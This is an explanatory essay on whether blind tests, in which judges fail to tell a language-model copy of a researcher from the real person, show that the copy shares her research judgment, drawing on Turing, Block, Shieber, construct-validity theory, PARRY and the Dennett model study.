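# Indistinguishability tests as evidence that a model has transferred a person's judgment

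## What is an indistinguishability test of a copied person, and what is it meant to show?

An indistinguishability test of a copied person is a blind comparison between a real person's answers and those of a language model built to write as that person would. People who know the person or the field read the unlabeled answers and try to pick out the real ones. The model passes if they cannot do so reliably. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on the forty papers that a safety researcher has published on detecting deception in language models. Ten of her colleagues read thirty pairs of answers to questions about her field, with one answer in each pair written by her and the other by the model. They pick hers about half the time, which is no better than chance. The laboratory now wants to give the model a batch of problems she has never worked on, and to spend money and computing time on its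 recommendations.

The case matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. One proposal there is to speed up safety research by running many imitations of trusted human researchers at once, each working faster than a person could. A laboratory could then rely on judgment it already has reason to trust, instead of the judgment of an AI system whose aims it cannot check. This works only if the imitations reproduce the researchers' judgment. If an imitation copies only a researcher's manner, the laboratory may be worse off than with an ordinary model, because readers would give the imitation's recommendations credit that only the researcher had earned.

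The researcher in this case is the *original*, and the model is the *copy*. The *corpus* is her papers, plus any messages or notes used in the training or the prompt. A *judge* is anyone the testers ask to tell the copy's answers from hers.

A copy can take several easily confused things from a corpus. *Style* is wording, tone, sentence form and habits of presentation, regardless of the claim being made. *Stated views* are positions the original has put in writing, which a copy can repeat without working them out. *Research judgment* is the ability to choose problems, methods and next steps, and to tell good arguments and results from bad ones. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions in a benchmark built from the papers of 217 AI researchers. The benchmark scores habits such as writing "feature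 manifold" where others write "embedding space", which are plainly style. It also scores whether a model avoids methods the author has criticised, which the model could do from stated views alone. A lasting preference for general theory over practical application when a technical trade-off forces the choice is closer to judgment, though a model might pick up even that from a few explicit remarks.

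An *off-corpus problem* is one for which the original's writings contain neither an answer nor a close analogue. These are the problems the laboratory cares about, but they are hard to find. Gu and colleagues approximated them by grouping each researcher's papers by topic, holding back the most recent topic and giving the models only the earlier ones. The held-back papers were typically about two years newer than the rest. This approximation is sensible but imperfect, because a person's new topic often grows out of the old one and a large model may have been exposed to the held-back papers in its general training.

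### The formats

The simplest format uses a single transcript. A judge reads one answer, or chats with one partner, and decides what produced it. *How Well Can LLMs Echo Us?* (2024) describes a test of this kind that Jones and Bergen ran with generic humans in 2023. A later study, IMPersona, used judges who knew the person the model was imitating. The judge can compare the transcript only with memory. A trusting judge will accept everything, so the testers have to mix in genuine transcripts and count how often judges reject those too.

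In a pair test, the judge sees two answers to the same question in random order, knows that exactly one is the original person's, and must choose which. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. Forcing a choice keeps a judge's tendency to accept answers as the original's from skewing the result, but the judge can use any difference between the answers to choose. A judge can be right every time by noticing that the copy writes longer paragraphs, without having an opinion on which answer is better reasoned.

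Testers can also hide one real answer among several machine answers. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) placed each of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answers beside four from a model. A judge who guesses is then right only one time in five, so a correct pick is stronger evidence that the judge can tell the person from the model. But four answers from the same model may resemble one another, and a judge who has never read the person's work could find the real answer by looking for the one that differs.

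Ranking collects more information from each judge. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, used ten years of a volunteer's private messages to build five copies of that person, each by a different method. They wrote sixty prompts, half everyday chat and half questions of opinion, and collected the volunteer's own reply to each. Judges saw the real reply and the five simulated ones in shuffled order and ranked all six by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. The main score was the selection rate, the share of first places each source won, which would be one in six if judges guessed. With six candidates, the real replies can win the most first places with well under half of the total, so ranking them first most often does not mean that judges reliably recognised them.

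The most elaborate format is a live three-way chat. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) uses a version called the Personal Imitation Game, in which an interrogator (the judge) shares a chat room with a target (the original) and an impersonator. Software hides the two players behind the aliases X and Y and sets a topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The target talks as usual while the impersonator mimics the target. Within ten minutes, the interrogator picks which player is the real target and marks their confidence on a slider. The researchers first ran the game with groups of three people who knew one another, to see how well humans do, and then had a language model play the impersonator. In the all-human rounds, a correct guess earned the interrogator and the target five dollars each, and a wrong guess earned the impersonator ten.

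In a live chat, the judge can follow up on a vague answer, which is impossible with fixed transcripts. The judge can also ask about shared memories, such as what they gave the target for a birthday, and Wellyanto and colleagues set the topics partly to prevent such questions. But a ten-minute chat about an assigned topic such as a stranded elephant gives the judge very little chance to observe expert judgment.

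### From Turing's game to a particular person

The three-party form goes back to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The standard is therefore a human impostor's success rate rather than a fixed percentage. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that the familiar figure of 70 percent correct identification after five minutes comes from a separate forecast about computers at the end of the century. The judge in Turing's version also knows that one of the two players is a machine, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*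 adds that a machine would have to survive such questioning over a good number of trials.

Judges must know a person to tell whether a reply sounds like her, though anyone can tell whether it sounds human. Guo and colleagues ran their ranking twice, once with seven acquaintances who had known the volunteer for at least three years and once with five strangers who had read a short profile. The acquaintances ranked the volunteer's real replies first more often than those of any copy, but the strangers did not. Passing with strangers as judges is therefore weak evidence that a copy imitates an individual well. For a test of research judgment, even friends may be unsuitable judges, since a friend can know a researcher's turns of phrase without being able to follow her proofs.

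In the Personal Imitation Game, the human impostor is a friend of the target, and friends sometimes win. A friend who passes as a researcher for ten minutes has shown some knowledge of her and an ability to imitate how she expresses herself, but nobody would conclude that the friend could run her research programme. A machine that does equally well has so far shown no more than the friend has.

Turing argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed could imitate a particular machine so well that no interrogator could tell them apart. The programmer would need the complete table of how that machine moves from one definite state to the next, and would have to write a new program for each machine. If the answers are indistinguishable, we can safely infer that the computer will also match the machine on new questions, because the table covers every possible input. No one has such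 a table for a person, so the builder of a copy relies on the corpus, which records only what the original wrote about the problems that interested her.

### Construct validity

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality that its users take it to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic statement of the idea. It defines a construct as an attribute that testers assume people have and show in their performance on a test. One of its examples, "ability to plan experiments", is a good part of what research judgment means here.

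Cronbach and Meehl contrasted construct validation with two more direct procedures. An employer who uses a block-stacking test to hire workers can check the scores against later performance on the job. A teacher can define the full range of material and draw test items from it. Neither procedure works well for research judgment, because there is no agreed measure of it and nobody can list the research problems of the next ten years. Cronbach and Meehl held that construct validation is necessary in such cases, when no outside criterion or defined body of content fully captures the quality being tested.

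One of their examples applies here almost unchanged. Suppose scores on some test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Reporting the correlation requires no interpretation, but saying that the test measures proneness to anxiety does. It might instead measure academic ambition, because an ambitious student would sweat too. To decide between the two, the investigator needs different observations, such as how much the high scorers sweat under a threat unrelated to their studies. In the same way, "the copy has her judgment" is one of several possible interpretations of the report that "her colleagues did no better than chance."

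Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, widened the idea of validity in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. He rejected treating the kinds of validity as substitutes for one another, and brought the uses and consequences of a score into a single concept. In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, Messick (1990) also stressed that validity comes in degrees. On this view, how valid an indistinguishability test is depends on what its result is used to justify. The same result might be enough to let the copy draft the researcher's routine correspondence, but far from enough to give it a research budget.

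Kane (1990) gives testers the clearest advice on this in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*. Kane argued that every interpretation of a score rests on a chain of inferences, and that validating it means writing out the chain and checking the steps. Kane's example is an algebra test that sorts students into calculus or a remedial course. Even there, the college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra, that the pass mark is in the right place and that the remedial course helps. Kane distinguished generalization, which means inferring from the observed answers to others of the same sort, from extrapolation, which means inferring to behaviour that differs in ways that may matter. Kane advised putting the effort into the most doubtful assumptions and watching for unstated ones.

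### The chain of inference

The laboratory's reasoning, written out in Kane's manner, has four steps. The judges fail to tell the copy from the original, so the answers match on these questions. Because the answers match, the judgment behind them matches too, and so the match will hold on new research problems.

The laboratory wants to generalize from a sample of ten colleagues and thirty pairs to competent judges and questions of this kind. It therefore needs enough trials to rule out a modest but real ability to spot the copy. It also needs evidence that these judges can recognize a bad imitation, which a *control copy* can supply. A control copy is a comparison system, such as the base model without any of her data or a copy of somebody else. If the judges accept it as readily as they accept the copy of her, their failure to spot her copy reveals more about them than about the copy.

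Judges may be unable to tell the copy from the person even when the two give different answers. Suppose she would recommend a small experiment and the copy recommends a large one. Both answers may sound like her, so a colleague may not know which is real. The judges' failure then shows only that each answer is plausible as hers, while the two disagree on what the laboratory wants to know. To establish a match, someone has to strip away the wording and record whether the two recommendations are the same. She should also answer some of the questions twice, weeks apart, because the copy should not be expected to agree with her more often than she agrees with herself.

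A copy can give the same answer as the person for different reasons. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a volunteer asked to choose between big and small cities preferred big ones because one meets all kinds of people there. The copy that judges ranked best on that prompt also chose big cities, but on the ground that small ones are too slow. This difference hardly matters in casual chat, but in research the reasons determine the answer when the problem changes. Evidence that the judgment matches therefore has to rule out that the copy is repeating a stated view or giving the answer that any well-read model would give. Control copies are useful again here, and Gu and colleagues included them by running each model with no author's history, with a different author's and with the right author's. If a copy of a researcher's rival agrees with her as often as her own copy does, her data did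 not produce the agreement. Testers can also alter a problem so that her reasons would lead her to a different answer, and see whether her copy gives that answer too.

The laboratory's whole plan depends on extrapolating, in Kane's sense, from the test to new research problems. Cronbach and Meehl observed that anyone who uses tests to predict behaviour in new situations has to rely on some general construct, since nobody has yet measured how the test relates to those situations. Here the construct is "her judgment". The direct evidence would come from off-corpus problems that she works through herself, with her answers locked away before anyone runs the copy. Because this would take up the time that the copy was meant to save her, a laboratory could do it only for a sample of the problems it has in mind.

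## Why would failure to tell the copy apart count as evidence?

A laboratory that cannot have the researcher work through many new problems must decide how much it can conclude from the blind comparison alone. The most developed arguments that it can conclude a good deal come from the philosophical debate about Turing's test. Philosophers in that debate asked whether a machine that talks like a person can think, but most of their reasoning also applies to whether a model that writes like one researcher judges as she does.

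### Evidence instead of proof

In his introduction to a collection on the Turing test, Stuart Shieber (2004) compares the test to measuring length. If nobody can distinguish an object from a metre rule in length, the object is a metre long. This works because everyone agrees that length is the relevant property, so a difference in colour doesn't matter. People don't agree on which properties are relevant to research judgment, and a judge comparing two answers may be looking at an irrelevant one.

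Moor (1976), in *An analysis of the turing test*, treated a pass as good inductive evidence of thinking, without claiming it was proof. A later paper by Moor rejects the common reading of the test as an operational definition, on which "thinking" would mean passing the test. On this view, the laboratory need not claim that having her judgment means passing. The copy's answers held up on thirty questions, so the laboratory expects them to hold up on similar ones and can change its mind if they do not.

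Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, recounts an exchange between Moor and Douglas Stalker about what kind of evidence passing the Turing test provides. Stalker held that anyone who infers thinking from a pass is inferring the best explanation for it, and that a better explanation is that the machine is merely following a computational procedure. Moor replied, in effect, that thinking explains the pass at least as well. Shieber doubts that this kind of argument could satisfy a determined sceptic, because it is hard to compare "the machine is intelligent" with "the machine is looking up its replies" without begging the question.

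For the copied researcher, the rival explanation is more specific than Stalker's. It is that the copy has only her style and stated views. Such a copy would be just as likely to pass on any question she has already answered in print as a copy that shares her judgment.

### How much can a short conversation probe?

Dennett, the philosopher whose answers a language model later imitated, thought Turing's test was strong enough as it stood. In *Can Machines Think?* (2004), an essay that first appeared in 1985, he defended the test as a quick probe of a vast range of abilities. *Daniel Dennett, Brainchildren* (2010), a blogger's review of a collection of his essays, summarizes his argument. To hold up one end of an intelligent conversation, a speaker needs experience of the world, some humour and a grasp of why the other person is asking, along with countless things that people do without noticing.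 The judge has to test only a few of these abilities, but the machine needs all of them because the judge may test any of them.

The idea is much older than computers. Descartes, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called reason "a universal instrument" and thought a machine would need a separate arrangement of its parts for every kind of action. He concluded that no machine could have enough arrangements to respond sensibly to whatever anyone said to it.

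French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, made the strongest claim for the power of ordinary questions. He argued that a judge can ask "subcognitive" questions, whose answers depend on associations a person builds up over a lifetime, such as which of two invented words would make a better name for a soap. He held that no computer without our experience of the world could pass a rigorous test of this kind, and that such questions could reveal even physical differences between the candidates.

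If this is right, a colleague with an hour to ask anything could learn a lot about a copy of the researcher. The colleague could give it a new proof with a mistake in it, describe two projects and ask which to fund, and then change one fact about the better project. A copy would need much more than her turns of phrase to match her responses throughout. French's questions are less useful to the laboratory, because they might expose a copy through its taste in soap names even if its research judgment were excellent.

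Dennett's confidence was conditional, though. *Turing Tests*, a short note to an AI mailing list (Firschein, 1986), reports his essay's conclusions that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used" and that weakened versions of it are everywhere. *The flawed Turing test*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates how a good probe becomes a weak one. A school inspector finds that the pupils answer questions about prime numbers with impressive speed and can all play passable Mozart. The inspector then learns that the principal expected these questions and that the pupils have studied almost nothing else for three years. Whoever built the copy likewise knew that the laboratory's thirty questions would all be about the researcher's field.

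Dennett's *Turing's Brainchild* compares Turing's test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns a delicate judgment into an indisputable result. A blind comparison similarly settles whether certain judges could spot the copy, but people can still dispute whether spotting it has anything to do with research judgment.

### The test as an interactive proof

Shieber tried to find a firmer basis for inferring a general ability from a few answers, using an idea from theoretical computer science. In an interactive proof, a verifier asks a prover questions chosen partly at random, and accepts the prover's claim with a small chance of error that she can calculate. Shieber's example uses two large graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The prover claims that they differ in structure. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles the labels on its points and asks the prover which one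 it was. If the structures differ, a capable prover can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right k times in a row is one in 2^k, which is less than one in a million after twenty rounds.

Shieber describes the judge in the Turing test as a verifier and the machine as a prover. The claim to be proved is that the machine has a general capacity to reply sensibly, whatever anyone asks. To show how a sample can support such a claim, Shieber imagines a black dartboard with a red region of unknown size. If 75 of 100 darts thrown at random land in the red, the red region very likely covers at least half the board.

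Shieber then estimates how likely a machine is to pass by luck. Suppose a machine has the general capacity if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible lines of questioning, and it passes the test if it replies sensibly to at least 75 percent of a random sample of k of them. The probability that a machine without the capacity passes is then at most about e^(−k/16), which is about one in 500 for a hundred samples and about one in 10^27 for a thousand.

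The calculation assumes that the darts land at random over the whole board. In the same way, the judge has to draw the questions uniformly and independently from everything that anyone could ask. A judge who keeps to topics that the machine can handle will produce an equally impressive transcript, but it won't be evidence of how the machine handles other topics. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo" and notes that an outside reader cannot recognise one from the transcript. Everyone else has to trust that the person who chose the questions chose fairly, including a laboratory that buys a copy because of a test the seller ran.

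### Block's table of answers

The best-known objection to Turing's test concerns a machine that would pass it without trickery, whatever the judge asked. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, keeping only those in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To make those remarks convincing, the programmers decide what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line, until the hour ends.

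This machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The intelligence in its replies belongs entirely to the programmers, who thought of every reply beforehand. A longer test would not rule the machine out, because the programmers could in principle prepare a long enough list for a test of any fixed length. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the machine produces it.

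Block gave a second example to show that people already think this way. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and holds his own against both by copying each one's moves to the other board. Once we know his method, we no longer take his performance as evidence that he plays well. Block argued that the more a system's performance echoes somebody else's intelligence, the weaker it is as evidence of the system's own.

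Block himself raised the objection that the table would be impossibly large, and illustrated it with numbers he admitted were arbitrary. If there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's test uses a hundred of them, the table must store 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means.

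Shieber grants this but argues that it makes no practical difference. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, while physics limits how much information the universe can hold. Shieber sets this limit at a deliberately generous 10^200 bits. English carries about one bit per character, so the number of possible conversations exceeds the limit at about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the critical length would be only about 800 words. So any real machine that passes repeated tests longer than this must be doing something other than looking up a complete table. Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and leaves open whether some other argument defeats the test.

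### Does the reply work for a copy with a corpus?

Shieber's reply holds only if the machine must be ready for every possible question. The storage needed for all possible questions grows exponentially with their length, but the storage for a fixed set of questions grows only in proportion to the size of the set, as Shieber points out. Suppose the laboratory's thirty questions call for answers of 300 words each. The answers total 9,000 words, or about 45,000 bits at Shieber's rate of five bits per word, and fit in six kilobytes. If the researcher's forty papers average 8,000 words, she has already published about 35 times as much text as the test requires. A copy could therefore physically pass such a test on stored material, provided that the material covers the questions.

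A language model can rephrase and combine what it has read, so it is not literally a lookup table like the Aunt Bertha machine. Block's paper also describes a closer match. He suggested that a machine might do as well as most people in a Turing test with only a small number of stored conversations and a bag of tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords and turning the user's remarks into questions. The copy's stored conversations would be the researcher's stated views. Its tricks would be her style and the general knowledge of a well-read model, which is far more effective than any trick in Weizenbaum's program.

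A copy that only echoes the researcher passes on her real judgments about questions she has considered, but it has nothing to pass on about a problem she has never thought about. That is a limitation even if the laboratory wants only her judgment and doesn't mind an echo. Block compares his machine with a two-way radio, which also has no intelligence of its own. The person at the other end of the radio hears the question before answering, whereas the programmers' influence on Block's machine ends when they finish the list.

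Using problems outside the corpus restores part of Shieber's reply, because the copy cannot retrieve the answers. It could still give the answer any competent model would give, phrased as she would phrase it. Shieber's argument was not meant to exclude this, because passing Turing's test required only a sensible answer, while the laboratory needs the answer she would give.

Shieber's 2004 chapter describes a different fix from David Dowe and Alan Hájek, who proposed requiring the program and its data to be small relative to its performance. This requirement would be hard to apply to a copy built on a large language model, because the model already contains an enormous amount of other people's writing.

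### What exactly does a pass guarantee?

Block also objected to letting human judges decide whether a machine thinks, because he thought it silly for the answer to depend on how gullible they were. Weizenbaum's program fooled many people in short conversations, and his own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A careful statement of what a pass establishes must therefore include who the judges were and what they asked.

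Suppose that a judge reads a question and one answer, and says either "original" or "copy". The judge's *advantage* is the size of the difference between two probabilities:

advantage = | P(judge says "original" when the original wrote the answer) − P(judge says "original" when the copy wrote it) |

Both probabilities are averages over some distribution of questions, such as those colleagues would ask about her field. A judge who accepts everything has an advantage of zero. A judge who accepts 80 percent of her answers and 70 percent of the copy's has an advantage of 0.10. In a pair test, this judge would be right 55 percent of the time by rating each answer separately and tossing a coin whenever the two ratings agree.

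A pass means that no judge in some class has an advantage above a small limit on that distribution of questions. The class might be people with a doctorate in her field who spend ten minutes on each answer. A real test only estimates the judges' advantage from a limited number of trials, but suppose for now that the laboratory has established a limit of 0.05.

That limit also applies to any feature that a judge in the class could check by reading an answer, such as whether a proposed experiment has a control group. Suppose that her proposals have one 90 percent of the time and the copy's only 60 percent. A judge who said "original" exactly when there was a control group would have an advantage of 0.30. No judge in the class has an advantage above 0.05, so the two rates can differ by at most 0.05. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction, because it turns the ability to detect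 the feature into the ability to detect the copy.

The same reasoning applies to what readers do with the answers. If the copy passes, a reviewer from the class who decides which proposals to fund will fund hers and the copy's at nearly the same rate, because otherwise the funding decisions could be used to tell them apart. So a pass would be quite a strong result for a laboratory that cared only about how these readers respond to answers to questions of this kind.

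The argument requires the class to include judges who make these checks. The ten colleagues in the example used whatever cues they noticed. From their failure we can infer a limit on the advantage of their own ways of reading, but little about a checklist that none of them tried.

Imperfect checking weakens the guarantee further. Suppose a colleague recognises a badly designed experiment 70 percent of the time and mistakes a good one for a bad one 30 percent of the time, whoever wrote it. The difference between her rate of bad designs and the copy's then appears in the colleague's verdicts at only 0.4 of its true size (0.7 minus 0.3), so the limit of 0.05 on the advantage becomes a limit of 0.125 on the difference in bad designs. If the colleague is no better than chance at recognising some flaw, the test sets no limit on how much more often the copy's designs have it.

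A pass also gives no evidence about consequences that judges can't detect by reading. Judges often can't tell by reading whether an experiment will work, which may be what the laboratory most wants to know.

Even with good judges, the guarantee can fail if the new questions differ from those in the test. Suppose one test question in fifty asks whether to abandon a failing project, and on those questions the copy answers so unlike her that any colleague would notice. On all the others, nobody can tell them apart. The average advantage is then 0.02, well within the limit. If half of the laboratory's new problems concern failing projects, the same colleagues would have an average advantage of 0.50 on the new problems, even though the test result was correct for the questions in the test.

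### How far should a pass change the laboratory's mind?

Moor and Stalker disagreed about which explanation of a pass is better. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, provides a way to compare the two. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose that before the test the laboratory thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the copy has acquired the researcher's judgment and a 90 percent chance that it has acquired only her style and stated views. A copy with her judgment would pass 90 percent of the time. A copy with only her style and stated views would pass 60 percent of the time, because the questions are close to her papers and the judges go largely by how the answers sound. Out of a thousand such copies, 100 would have her judgment, and 90 of those would pass. Of the other 900, 540 would pass. Only 90 of the 630 passing copies would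 have her judgment, so a pass raises the probability from 10 percent to about 14 percent.

Suppose the laboratory has a harder test, which a copy with only her style and stated views would pass 5 percent of the time. The same 90 copies with her judgment pass, but only 45 of the others do, so the probability that a copy has her judgment after a pass is 90 out of 135, or about 67 percent. How much a pass raises the probability therefore depends mainly on how often a style-only copy would pass. Even if every copy with her judgment passed the easier test, a pass would raise the probability only to about 16 percent.

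Failing the easier test would be more informative than passing it. Only 10 of the hundred good copies fail, compared with 360 of the others, so a failure cuts the probability that a copy is good from 10 percent to under 3. A laboratory could reasonably use such a test to discard bad copies without trusting the ones that pass.

People who disagree about the starting figure can still agree on how strongly passing a test counts as evidence. Someone who began at 50 percent would move to 60 percent if the copy passed the easier test and to about 95 percent if it passed the harder one.

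A longer test doesn't make up for an easy one. In Shieber's calculation, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, but that error is the chance that an incapable machine was lucky in the questions it got. If the questions require only good style and a good memory for her opinions, a copy with both doesn't need luck to pass, and it would probably pass again on another thirty questions of the same kind.

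How the builder made the copy matters too. *The flawed Turing test* argues that a pass is weaker evidence when the designers were aiming at the test. It contrasts such a system with one built to track rats across a city, which would be startling if it could hold a conversation. A copy of a researcher is at the opposite extreme, because its builder trains or prompts it to produce text like hers. This raises the pass rate even of copies that have none of her judgment, and the laboratory can measure the increase only by testing such copies as controls. Without that figure, it does not know whether its pass is closer to the 14 percent case or the 67 percent case.

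## What have the tests found so far?

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist in Stanford University's computer science department, ran a control of this kind in the early 1970s. He had written a program that imitated a paranoid patient, and expert judges could not tell its interviews from those with real patients. He then gave other judges a deliberately bad version of the program, and they could not tell it from a real patient either.

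### PARRY, the simulated patient

Colby's program, PARRY, played a hospital patient answering a psychiatrist's questions over a teletype, a typewriter linked to a computer. Unlike the copied researcher, this patient was invented, and judges compared the program with real patients with the same diagnosis. PARRY therefore only had to pass for someone with that diagnosis, which is easier than passing for somebody the judges know. But Colby used professional judges, several versions of the program and a control, a combination that the recent tests of copied individuals lack.

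Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...*, explain how the program PARRY worked. It searched each sentence the interviewer typed for word patterns classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult such as "You are mentally ill" raised a number for anger, while a threat, such as asking whether the Mafia knew where the patient was, raised a number for fear. Both numbers contributed to a third, for mistrust. PARRY then chose a ready-made sentence from a list to suit the topic and the three levels. The patient was only suspicious in the weak version, but in the strong version he had delusions about the Mafia and the numbers rose faster.

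In choosing to simulate paranoia, Colby and Hilf pointed out that psychiatrists often disagree about diagnoses but agree well about who is paranoid, even from short typed transcripts. The judges therefore shared an idea of what the program was supposed to imitate. A laboratory that asks colleagues about a researcher's judgment can't assume that they share an idea of that judgment.

Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974) gives the fullest account of the tests. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient, without knowing that either might be a program. After every reply they rated, from 0 to 9, how paranoid that reply was and how paranoid the patient seemed overall. Another 33 psychiatrists rated transcripts of these interviews, along with an interview with a patient who was not paranoid. They gave that patient almost all zeros, so they were not rating everyone interviewed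 by teletype as paranoid.

Of the 41 judges, 15 rated PARRY higher overall, 20 rated the real patient higher and six rated the two equally. Colby took the fairly even split as support for the model. However, judges rated the strong version as more paranoid than the patients and the weak version as less paranoid, so the split was even partly because it combined the two versions' results. Better evidence for the model was that changing its settings moved the ratings as Colby expected.

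None of these judges had to say which patient was a machine. To find out whether psychiatrists could, Colby and Hilf sent 100 of them, chosen at random, pairs of transcripts, one from PARRY and one from a patient, and told them that one of each pair came from a program. Forty-one replied, and 21 of them (51 percent) were right. Critics might object that psychiatrists know little about computers, so Colby and Hilf sent the same pairs to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48 percent) were right.

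The transcripts came from interviews that were easy for PARRY. Colby and Hilf did not tell the interviewing psychiatrists about the program because they wanted to prevent irrelevant questions, so nobody asked a question designed to expose a machine. Interviewers could type only one sentence at a time, and an assistant corrected the spelling of each sentence before passing it to PARRY. Only three real patients took part, one of them six times. Colby and Hilf conceded that their model would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews themselves.

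### Colby's control

By 1974 Colby thought that asking judges to pick out the machine was a poor use of their time, because he mainly wanted to know how to improve the model. The builder learns nothing about the model's faults when judges fail to spot it, and even when they succeed, the builder still has to find out how they recognized it.

His alternative was to have judges rate PARRY and the real patients on particular qualities. He sent pairs of transcripts to another 400 psychiatrists, in three groups, and each group rated the replies on four of twelve qualities. PARRY scored significantly higher than the patients on six of them, including anger, suspiciousness and failure to understand language. The patients scored higher on delusions. Colby found no significant difference on the other five, but the judges disagreed with one another about two of those, depression and mania, so the lack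 of a difference is weak evidence that PARRY resembled the patients on them. Psychiatrists' ratings thus distinguished PARRY from the patients on several qualities, even though psychiatrists had guessed at random when asked to name the machine.

The control, a program called RANDOM-PARRY, produced PARRY's sentences in random order, whatever the interviewer typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and Colby sent the transcripts, again paired with interviews of real patients, to 200 more psychiatrists. Of the 69 who said which was the machine, 34 (49 percent) were right. RANDOM-PARRY had passed as easily as PARRY. Colby concluded in *Validation* that a test is weak if a model this poor can pass it.

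The ratings did separate the two programs. RANDOM-PARRY scored highest on failure to understand language, thought disorder and bizarreness, the real patients scored lowest, and PARRY scored in between. So the same kind of judge, reading the same kind of transcript, could tell that PARRY was better than its random version and worse than a person once Colby asked about specific traits.

RANDOM-PARRY is close to a style-only copy, because it had all of PARRY's wording but its answers had no connection to the questions. If such a control passes as often as the copy it is compared with, a pass is no evidence that the copy has anything more than the right wording.

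The result may be partly due to the choice of paranoia. In one interview, PARRY answered a question about avoiding the underworld by saying that nobody has any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist remarked that the reply did not follow, then suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. Doctors expect some evasion from paranoid patients, so they can attribute a program's failures to the illness. A colleague might similarly explain away an odd recommendation from a researcher known for unorthodox ideas.

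### The copy of Daniel Dennett

The later test most similar to the laboratory's case used a copy of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* describes how Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser built the copy in March 2022. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had introduced in 2020, which means that they continued its training on chosen texts. They used 15 books and 269 articles that Dennett supplied, about three million tokens (words or pieces of words) in all.

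The researchers wrote ten questions on themes from Dennett's work, such as the self and free will. Dennett answered each in 40 to 122 words before the model produced anything. The researchers then collected four of the model's answers to each question. They didn't select for quality, but they discarded answers that were much shorter than Dennett's, one that referred to him in the third person and one that might have caused offence. Two of Dennett's longer answers were hard to match in length, and for one of them the model needed 22 attempts to produce four answers that were long enough. The researchers also cut the model's answers to about the length of Dennett's and made the punctuation uniform, so that judges could not use dashes and quotation marks as clues.

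Three groups, 425 people in all, tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five. The 25 experts on his work, whom Dennett or Strasser had nominated, were right 51 percent of the time, and the 302 readers of Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog were right 48 percent of the time. The 98 paid participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, had to pick the answer by "the actual human philosopher". They were right 24 percent of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 20 percent expected from guessing.

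The researchers had predicted that experts would get at least 80 percent right. The actual figure was about halfway between that prediction and chance, so people can describe the study as a success or a failure for the copy. The copy did better than expected, since people who had read thousands of pages of Dennett were wrong about half the time. But it did not pass, because the experts still did far better than chance. The experts also rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how much it sounded like something Dennett might say, and gave his own answers 3.73 on average and the model's 2.34. The paid participants rated how much each answer sounded like a real philosopher, and gave Dennett's answers 3.11 and the model's 3.08.

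The experts' greater knowledge of Dennett seems to have helped them little. Sixty-eight percent of them had read more than a thousand pages of his work, compared with 18 percent of the blog readers, yet the two groups did about equally well. With only 25 experts, the test could have missed a modest advantage. Most of the blog readers had advanced degrees in philosophy, so it is also possible that people succeed at the test mainly through general training in the subject and that detailed knowledge of one author adds little.

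### Where the experts went wrong

The average was 51 percent, but results varied widely between questions. Experts did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with 80 and 76 percent right. Dennett had called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model mostly used their surnames, and some participants noticed. Experts also did well on the nature of the self (72 percent) and on whether animals suffer (64 percent), apparently without a similar clue.

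The experts did worst on the question of whether a robot could have beliefs. Only five of the 25 chose Dennett's answer, the number expected from guessing. Dennett had written that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they cannot act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Eleven experts chose a machine answer according to which some existing robots may already have beliefs. Respondents later explained that Dennett's reply seemed to conflict with his early work. Dennett told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence, because he did regard chess computers as very limited agents.

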